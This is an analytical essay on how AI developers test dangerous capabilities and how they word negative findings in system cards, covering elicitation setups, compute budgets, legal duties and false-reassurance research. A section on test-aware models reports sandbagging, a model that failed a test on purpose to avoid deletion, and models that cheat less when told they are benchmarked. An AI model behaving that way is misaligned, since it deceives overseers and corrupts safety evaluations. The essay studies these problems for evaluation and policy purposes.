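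In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, and that the older Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models, so Anthropic's results reflected its test setup more than progress from one model to the next.

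Sometimes a small change to the test setup is enough. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. Its score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder. In one game, it solved all six levels, while no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any beyond the first. The original scores had puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. If a model fails at something that looks easier than what it does elsewhere, testers can treat the mismatch as a sign that the setup may be at fault.

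Test results also depend on how much the testers tell the model. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested AI agents on multi-step attacks in simulated computer networks and varied how much information the agents received about the task. The model Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the attacks at the lowest level of information, 20.1% at the middle and 55.7% at the highest. None of the levels included working exploits or guides to writing them. The relevant figure depends on what a real attacker would know. It may be closer to 15% for an intruder with no inside knowledge and closer to 56% for a disgruntled employee.

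Testers can measure this gap by running the same tasks with several setups and publishing all the scores. At least one setup should come from another team, because a team that builds every setup itself will probably repeat the same mistakes in each.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For a dangerous capability, the better figure again depends on whether an attacker can recognise a success, but testers can avoid choosing by reporting the share of tasks solved within one, ten and a hundred attempts. *RangeFactory* ran each combination of model, network and information level only once, so its figures can't show how much repeated attempts would help.

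### Computing budget and the RNA design task

A model also needs enough computing power to work through a hard problem. One of Anthropic's tests for novel biological weapons is a harmless exercise in RNA design. The model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unknown experiment, and must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 people since 2018, mostly specialists in machine learning for biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Claude Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It made eight attempts.

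Outside reviewers estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They assumed a price of about $50 per million tokens and wages of roughly $150 to $250 an hour for scientists in the field. On those figures alone, the human time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the reviewers presumably included other costs, such as the processor. The gap also depends on measuring resources in money, since the participants and the model had similar budgets in hours.

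Mythos 5.1's average scores on this task beat Anthropic's first benchmark, the 75th percentile of the human participants, and on prediction they also beat the 90th. One of its eight runs predicted the scores better than the best human did. The reviewers worry that a larger computing budget would have raised its scores further, and Anthropic's own results give some reason to think so. In a second version of the test, each model received eight graded reports by an older model, 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But Anthropic changed the reports, the time and the tokens together, so we can't tell how much the extra computing contributed.

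A higher score would not by itself have changed Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic calls the tested ability "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences, and it based its conclusion mainly on weaknesses that experts saw in the model's ideas and judgment. Still, the score is only a lower bound on how good Mythos 5.1 is at sequence design.

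Testers can measure the effect of computing power by raising it in steps and changing nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card similarly shows performance at different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score.

### Safeguards, extra training and later users

Safeguards left on during a test can also lower a score. Refusals reduced Mythos 5.1's results in red teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests for known weapons, so Anthropic relied partly on the helpful-only version, which has the refusals removed. But removing them may have made the model less capable. Anthropic suspects that this version has somewhat worse scientific judgment than the released model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in its conclusions.

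Testers could separate the two effects with harmless tasks that require the same skills as the dangerous ones. If the helpful-only version does worse on the harmless tasks, removing the refusals has weakened it. If the two versions do equally well on the harmless tasks but differ on the dangerous ones, refusals are the more likely explanation.

Testers can also train a model on the task, which is called fine-tuning. A model may have most of the skills it needs but fail because it has never seen the format of the problem or the order of the steps. Testers can measure how much this matters by training on more and more examples and reporting how the score changes. Fine-tuning matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model. If the weights stay private, an attacker would have to steal them or misuse a fine-tuning service.

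Some improvements come only after release, when far more people work with the model than during testing. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on many benchmarks keep rising even when the underlying model stays the same. The gains can come quickly. GPT-5.6 went live on July 9, 2026, according to the news site Forkast, and OpenAI published the tripled puzzle score less than three weeks later.

A developer cannot measure future improvements in testing methods before release, but it could retest last year's models with the best current methods and publish how much each score has changed. The cases above are a poor guide to the typical change, because people noticed them for their large gaps. A record of all the developer's models would be a fairer sample, and the developer could cite it when reporting that a new model lacks a capability.

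### When is a failure good evidence?

Strong elicitation can make a negative finding credible, but its strength has to be judged against a particular attacker. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Developers have some advantages because they can use a version of the model without safeguards and fine-tune it on dangerous tasks, but they would lose those advantages if someone stole the weights. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart judged that existing evaluations did not meet their standard.

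The standard is easier to meet for some attackers than for others. A developer can probably get more out of its model than an amateur can, but it is much less clear that the developer can outdo a government weapons programme with its own specialists. This is a problem for CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. Such a team might not bother with a model that only matches its own staff, but it would have good reason to invest heavily in one that could replace experts it cannot hire.

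Some developers accept that testers should match the resources an attacker would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which says that elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in its threat models. The assessment gave the policy 75% on this point, partly because it did not say what resources it assumed those actors had. Without that information, an outsider can't judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

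Scaling curves can help show whether the testers stopped too early. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers can't say much about its limit. If the score has levelled off, more of the same resource will probably not help, but a different setup might. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3, which used a different harness from the standard one, cost about $19,000, while the weaker run with the standard harness cost $26,000.

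A score that stays at zero is hard to interpret if the test records only complete successes. The model might be stuck at the first step, or it might finish nine steps out of ten every time. *RangeFactory* therefore also records how far each agent gets along the attack chain. A model that never gets past the first step, even with more time and better tools, is much more reassuring than one that repeatedly fails at the last step.

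Attempts by experts provide better evidence when the experts can say what is missing and then try to supply it. Anthropic did some of this in its case on CB-2. Its reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely came up with new ideas, presented overly optimistic plans and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Better prompts and tools partly fixed these problems, but Anthropic writes that the gaps in ideas and knowledge "remain even with persistent effort". This is more informative than a low score because the testers identified a weakness and reported that they had failed to fix it.

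Even expert testers may miss some of what a model can do. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process", including for researchers with a lot of experience working with language models. In one exercise, some of its science fellows found that they needed their expertise just to ask questions that produced useful answers.

Another exercise paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease expert. Those two scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants rated the task as impossible without the model.

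The exercise had no teams without AI, so it can't show how much the model or the pairing contributed. It was also about defence, and planning is only part of developing a weapon. But it suggests that, with skilled help, Mythos 5.1 may come closer to replacing scarce expertise than it appears to when biologists use it alone. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. A test of whether a model can replace specialists should probably include skilled model users as well as people who know biology.

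### Models that suspect a test

All the methods so far assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, may do so however good the tools and however large the budget. The law firm CMS summarised the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 findings in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously.

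*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The case shows that a model can sandbag without a direct order, but not how often models do so when they have no such reason to fail.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In UK AI Security Institute testing cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That drop may not be good news, because the Opus figures show that a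 newer model can mention tests less often than its predecessor while recognising them more often.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

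In a smaller experiment, a newer model did change its behaviour when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work "very tentative".

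Both studies measured how models behave, and neither tested whether they hide what they can do. They suggest that what a model thinks a test is about can change its result, in a direction that is hard to guess. A test that is obviously about weapons might therefore give a different score from a scientist's ordinary request for the same skill. Testers can check this by measuring the same skill within harmless tasks and comparing the scores. They can also report how often the model voiced suspicion and whether it performed worse in those cases. But if models rarely voice their suspicions, finding no difference is only weak reassurance.

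Fine-tuning is a partial defence, because training a model on correct answers may bring out an ability it was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people already have correct answers to train on. They have them for known software weaknesses, for example, but not for undiscovered kinds of attack. The defence is therefore weaker for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, than for CB-1.

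A developer should not write that it has ruled out sandbagging merely because it saw none. It can say what it looked for and, as a positive control, report how often its checks catch a model that researchers have deliberately made to underperform.

### How to report the gap that remains

Readers need a few facts about the elicitation to judge a negative result. The table lists them for the RNA design task, which Anthropic describes in more detail than many developers would.

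| What the reader needs to know | Mythos 5.1 on the RNA design task |
|---|---|
| Which version the testers used | The final version, not the helpful-only one |
| Tools and help | A graphics processor, standard Python libraries and minimal prompting |
| Attempts | Eight, with the average compared to human scores |
| Budget for each attempt | Two hours of tool use and one million tokens |
| Training on the task | None mentioned |
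| Comparison group | 57 people, told to spend two to three hours at most |
| Effect of more resources | Every measure improved with past reports, 24 hours and two million tokens, all added together |

It would also help to know what resources the developer assumes an attacker has. A well-funded team designing a new weapon would not stop after 24 hours, so the larger budget is more relevant for CB-2, and even that may be too small.

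François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that he accepts different settings for different companies' models "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That is probably enough for a puzzle benchmark, but a report on a dangerous capability should also estimate how far the result might be from what the model can actually do.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about this. They place models on a single scale of danger and treat the highest level that the tests detect as an estimate of the true level. Because the tests can miss abilities, the estimate tends to be too low. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests fail to detect the crossing is:

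P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to y

Here r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u. Suppose sensitivity is constant and the tests would catch a model one unit above the threshold half the time. They would then miss a model two units above it 25% of the time, and one only a tenth of a unit above it 93% of the time. On average, the estimate would be about 1.4 units too low.

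Tests like these support the claim that a model is probably not far above the threshold much better than the claim that it is below it. The numbers are only illustrative, since hardly anyone knows how sensitive real tests are. Bova and colleagues also assume that danger can be measured on a single scale and that tests never show an ability the model lacks. But the pattern should hold for any test that is more likely to detect a model far above the threshold than one just above it, and it matters most for models near the threshold.

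Testers who have varied the setup can report their results as a range. For Kimi-K3, an accurate summary of the *RangeFactory* results would be "The model completed between 15% and 56% of the attacks, depending on how much it knew about the task. It had one attempt at each, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour." The range covers only the setups that the testers tried, so it is not a confidence interval, and the model's true maximum may be higher.

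Testers should say what they did not vary instead of guessing a number for its effect. The same summary could continue, "We did not test repeated attempts, longer runs or training on similar attacks. Each could raise the success rate, and we do not know by how much." That statement would still be true if someone later reached an 80% success rate by giving Kimi-K3 ten attempts.

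## How do developers word negative findings, and who checks them?

The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives three verdicts of different strength on known chemical and biological weapons. In the executive summary, Anthropic judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the main text, it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed it. After presenting the test results, it concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

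The main text is firmer about novel weapons than the summary. The summary mentions "some uncertainty", while the main text says "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" and qualifies this only with "in our estimation" in the next sentence.

An engineer can ignore these differences, because all three CB-1 wordings lead to the same safeguards. But a critic can later quote the summary to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or the results section to argue that Anthropic played it down.

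### From "ruled out" to "treated as"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and security for the first time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although Anthropic had been able to do so for every earlier model. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon. In the same paragraph as the ASL-3 statement, it said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, Level 4.

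Anthropic based its decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4 partly on a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. A developer looking for proof of danger could have called this inconclusive, because a better plan doesn't show that someone could acquire a weapon. But Anthropic's policy at the time required evidence of safety to avoid the stricter protections, so an inconclusive result was enough to trigger them.

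OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the agent as "High capability" in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

A developer that says a model will be "treated as dangerous" is describing how it will act, not what the model can do, so no later test can prove the statement wrong. But readers can easily shorten the phrase to "dangerous", and if no harm follows, the developer will seem to have raised a false alarm.

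A developer that already has safeguards in place also has less reason to find out whether the model needs them. Anthropic writes that it may "spend less time discussing" whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already running. This saves effort on a question that no longer affects the release, but it leaves a poorer measurement to compare the next model against.

OpenAI could not rely on safeguards when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, since anyone can remove them from a downloaded model. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and reported that it still did not reach High capability. It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below that level. Because OpenAI reported this comparison, readers will know to trust the gpt-oss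 finding less if o3 turns out to be more dangerous than the company thought.

Google DeepMind judges its models against critical capability levels, at which it believes a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses the model against both kinds of level.

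On AI research, the Argon report follows a negative finding, "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", directly with a positive one, "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The second finding counters any reading of the first as proof that AI does not help with research. However, "significant" is ambiguous, since it could mean statistically detectable or large enough to matter. A figure would be better, such as the largest acceleration that Google's evidence does not rule out.

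The table sets these wordings side by side.

| Wording | Example | What the developer needs to support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruled out" | Anthropic on Opus 4 and Level 4 protections | Tests that would probably have found the capability |
| "Does not cross the threshold" | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 | A defined line, and evidence that the model falls short of it |
| "Ruling out is not possible" | Anthropic on Opus 4 and Level 3 protections | An account of what the tests left open |
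| "Treated as" capable | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and biology | A decision to apply safeguards |
| Weaker than a model already below the threshold | OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b | A fair comparison, and a sound verdict on the other model |
| "No significant" effect | Google DeepMind on Gemini 4 Argon and AI research | A stated size above which an effect would count as significant |

"Ruled out" is the most useful wording for readers when it is true, but it needs the strongest evidence. "Ruling out is not possible" needs much less evidence, and a developer can honestly write it about almost any model it has tested badly. Readers therefore need to know whether the developer could not rule out the capability because the results were worrying or because the tests were poor.

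### How Anthropic's wording changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners for cyber defence. The card was the first under the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It put less emphasis on deciding whether the model had crossed particular capability thresholds and more on an overall judgment of the risk. Many of the more objective tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to separate a worrying model from an acceptable one.

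| Subject | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Risk "very low but not negligible" | Risk "low, but still not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Risk would stay "low (with substantial uncertainty)" even after general release | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" |
| Misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend | Risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Risk "low rather than very low" |
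| Automated AI research | Below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model" | Threat model "not applicable" |

Most readers want to know how great the risk is, and statements about risk take safeguards into account, unlike statements about ability. But they are harder to check. An outsider can repeat a virology test and dispute the score, but Anthropic attaches no probabilities to "low" and "very low". For novel weapons, its headline was a risk rating in April and a capability verdict in September, so readers can't tell from the headlines whether its view changed.

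The rating for misalignment shows how to withdraw a reassurance. Anthropic stated that it had changed the rating from "very low" to "low", and explained that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave. The wording for known weapons also changed by one word, but the September card refers readers to the August risk report for the reasons. Someone who read only the September card would not know that the wording had changed.

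Anthropic's wording on automated AI research became more confident. In April, the company concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. By September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Its reasons were that it saw no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff.

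In November, the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 met more resistance. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the threshold. He reports that days before the card came out, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold is still a doubling, the estimate falls just short of it and the range extends well past it. "Our best estimate is slightly below the threshold, and we cannot rule out that the true figure is above it" would fit that evidence better than "not applicable". Anthropic could still reply that the measured speed-up is not sustained or that AI is not the whole cause, but readers would know what the disagreement was about.

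The April card also shows how a set of accurate negative findings can leave out the main danger. Anthropic concluded that the four kinds of catastrophic risk listed under its policy "remain low", but cyberattacks were not among them. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and this was the main reason Anthropic did not release it generally. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. The card describes the cyber abilities prominently elsewhere, but someone who read only the threshold verdicts would have missed them.

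Anthropic wrote "Current risks remain low" and said in the next sentence that it saw "warning signs" about whether it could keep them low. A critic who quotes the first sentence against a later warning will have to leave out the second.

### The evidence behind "below CB-2"

Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons rests mainly on experts' opinions of how much the model helped them. The company asked specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rate its contribution from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A 4 requires rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

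The biologists gave a median score of 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third scored it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

The experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the work, so the plans partly reflect their own knowledge. Anthropic's in-house science fellows received similar instructions, but their plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the protocols and logistics. This difference supports the verdict, because a model that could replace rare expertise should have helped the less specialised fellows more than it did.

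The reviewers' descriptions of the errors are more useful than the scores. The model got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. A team that used the model because it had no leading specialist would struggle to notice them.

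Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, though they had several objections. They worked largely from Anthropic's own account, so their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from the published evidence, but not that the evidence is complete.

Their first point was that the verdict depends on subjective ratings by very few people, perhaps fewer than ten. Even if Anthropic had picked ten experts at random from everyone qualified, and all had scored the model below 4, up to about 26% of qualified experts might still give it a 4, the same upper bound as for ten failed trials. The chemists' scores ranged from 0 to expert level, which shows how much the result can depend on whom the company asks.

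The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, and suspected under-elicitation in the RNA design task. They doubted that human assessments, which take time, would remain practical as models improve faster and developers have less time to test each one.

The reviewers' most serious complaint was about independence. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to test its AI research abilities, but disclosed no comparable outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers want a third party to see all the non-public data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion.

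Anthropic had external specialists take part in the red teaming and independent experts grade the exercise on crop disease. It also writes that external evaluators contribute to its decisions in its "systemic risk areas". So outsiders may have tested the model's biological abilities more widely, but readers cannot see what they found. Anthropic was more specific in April, when it wrote that outside groups, including government organisations, had tested Mythos Preview in areas that included chemical and biological risks.

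For Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, Anthropic reported another exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. They estimated 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

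The estimated time saved rose from 8.4 to 15 days, a large increase for a model that received the same CB-2 verdict as its predecessors, but CB-2 is not about time saved. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. Mowshowitz accepts the verdict but doubts that the method will reveal when a later model is about to cross the threshold.

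Anthropic describes the same model very differently to customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits it with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and designing three working electronic devices from scratch. Both descriptions can be true, since a proposed solution in theoretical physics may be much easier to check than a biological plan, which can look convincing until someone tries it in a laboratory. But readers who see both documents will wonder why a model that solves open problems in physics has poor scientific judgment in biology, and a sentence in the card could explain the difference.

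### Do the results support the conclusions?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman mainly argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report test results, on which their models often score well, and then conclude that a model is not too dangerous without explaining why. If a model beats human experts on a biology test, for example, readers need to know why the developer still thinks it offers little help with a weapon. Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies' tests fail to bring out their models' full capabilities, and that the companies publish too little for outsiders to judge how large the shortfall is.

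A conclusion can be correct even if the company did not explain it. The companies may have had good reasons that they kept private, especially in biology, where a full account of what a model gets wrong could help an attacker. But they could still have stated which results would have changed their conclusions.

Anthropic's September card addresses part of this criticism. For its tests on known weapons, it gives the model's score next to the score that would count as notable. On two long virology tasks, that threshold was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that include images, experts averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. Readers can follow how Anthropic went from these results to treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

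Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA screening test, whose grading it distrusts. This counts in the company's favour because the test had produced a reassuring result.

For CB-2, though, readers still cannot see what would have reversed the verdict. Anthropic explains which weaknesses it found, but not how much better the model's ideas or judgment would have to be to change the result. Mowshowitz writes that the company gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. A developer with good judgment can reach the right answer this way, but outsiders have to trust that judgment each time.

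Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, reports a negative finding that is much easier to check. Epoch tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently developed. The two models in the main comparison had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

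The result includes a size and a human comparison, and it is clear what would have counted as success. A later model that matched the human method would not show that Epoch was wrong about these two models.

The finding is also limited to one research problem and two models, both of which had newer successors by the time Epoch published. Epoch tested two newer models as well, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Those models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show how well they would invent one on their own. Each new test of this kind needs a discovery recent enough that the models haven't been exposed to it.

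Epoch's result does not contradict METR's estimate that AI nearly doubles the pace of research inside Anthropic, because models can save researchers a great deal of time on code and experiments without being able to make a discovery unaided. An accurate account of Epoch's result would say that the two models could not match this human discovery on their own, not that AI cannot do AI research.

### Outside review before and after release

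An outside group can help with a negative finding by running a test or by checking whether the developer's conclusion follows from all the tests. METR mostly did the first for Mythos 5.1. But a sentence such as "METR's findings were consistent with our assessment" can easily make readers think METR approved the assessment.

METR and SecureBio have also reviewed material from Anthropic's risk reports, and such reviews come closer to checking a conclusion. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card cite SecureBio's work as an example of the independent biological assessment they want. But Anthropic publishes risk reports less often than it releases models. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of July 15, so a review of that report could not cover Mythos 5.1.

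For gpt-oss, OpenAI sought outside criticism earlier, asking experts including METR to comment on its method before the release. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and which it had not. A list of rejected recommendations is especially useful because it shows readers where experts thought the tests fell short.

Researchers have also reviewed Google DeepMind's public safety case on scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues a goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. This one reported a negative finding, arguing that a model was unable to scheme. The reviewers used a standard method for examining such arguments and found new problems that affected the scope of the case and how far people could rely on it for decisions. They could do this because Google DeepMind had published its argument as well as its conclusion.

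Ratings of companies cannot replace such reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its varied use of external testers, while Anthropic got the highest grade overall. A good grade shows that a company's practices compare well with its competitors', but any particular negative finding could still be wrong.

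### Legal duties and the new auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

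The rule on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This probably protects a company whose careful tests missed a capability. It is less likely to protect one that wrote "the model cannot do this" when its own staff had seen the model succeed. Many negative findings are misleading because of underpowered tests or convenient wording. These fall between the two cases, and a court would have to decide whether they were reasonable.

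The law may also encourage vagueness. A developer could be penalized for a clear statement that turns out to be misleading, but probably not for a paragraph too heavily qualified to be informative. Its lawyers will therefore tend to prefer "we cannot exclude the possibility" to a figure.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers developers' testing in more detail. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For each model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on their tests and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies that want to follow the code, with sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, rigorous tests and independent external assessors.

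The code requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception makes the wording of earlier negative findings more important, because a developer can use an old finding to justify less testing of a new model. An error in the first assessment could then carry over to the second.

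Developers send much of what they report under the code to the AI Office and not to the public. That may help the regulator, which can see details that would be dangerous to publish, but it is little help to a journalist trying to interpret two sentences in a system card. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will treat weak evidence.

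According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance frameworks, while Google has not. A single framework makes it easier to see which definition of a threshold a verdict refers to. Anthropic avoids some of the confusion that two frameworks could cause by stating that its CB-1 and CB-2 definitions apply under both its voluntary policy and its compliance framework.

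In the United States, outside auditors are due to start work under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

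How much these audits improve negative findings will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures would have to pass a developer that ran its tests carefully but claimed more than the tests could show. To catch that error, the auditor would need to compare the published claim with the test records.

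## What do people hear when told that a test found nothing?

An accurately reported negative finding can still mislead readers. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because most people who take a screening test get a negative result and no screening test catches every case. A patient who takes "negative" to mean "no risk" has false reassurance, which means believing the risk is lower than the result supports.

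In 2001, Marteau, Senior and Sasieni tested what women took a "normal" result to mean on a smear test, which checks for signs of cervical cancer, and how to correct their misunderstandings. Some women also misunderstand real results. In *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results*, almost a quarter of women who had received a normal result wrongly reported that they definitely did not have cervical cancer.

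### One extra sentence

*Impact of residual risk messaging to reduce false reassurance following test-negative results* (Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,200 British adults imagined taking a rapid COVID-19 test without having symptoms. They all read that the result was negative, but the researchers randomly varied the text that followed. Participants then chose the statement that best described their situation. The correct answer was "I am most likely not infectious with coronavirus".

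| What followed "Your coronavirus test result is negative" | Chose the correct answer | Thought they were not infectious at all |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 45% |
| "It's likely you were not infectious when the test was done" | 71% | 28% |
| The same, plus "But there is still a chance you may be infectious" | 89% | 10% |
| Both sentences, plus a diagram with numbers | 91% | 8% |

The last column comes from the manuscript that the peer reviewers saw, *Reducing false reassurance following negative results from asymptomatic coronavirus (Covid-19) testing*.

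"Likely not infectious" implies some chance of being infectious, but more than a quarter of the people who read it missed this. Stating the chance outright corrected most of them. Some people may have recognised the correct answer because it resembles the wording of the messages, but this can't easily explain the rise from 71% to 89%, since the second message resembles the answer as closely as the third does.

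Earlier research on smear tests had found a similar effect. Batteux and colleagues report that the odds of understanding were about five times higher when women were told that there was still a risk of cervical cancer than when they were told that their risk was lower than average.

The diagram added little to understanding. People who saw it rated the test as more accurate than the other groups did, even though the diagram assumed a test that misses half of all infections. The researchers suggest that people associate numbers with accuracy. If so, a system card full of scores may make its tests look more reliable than they are.

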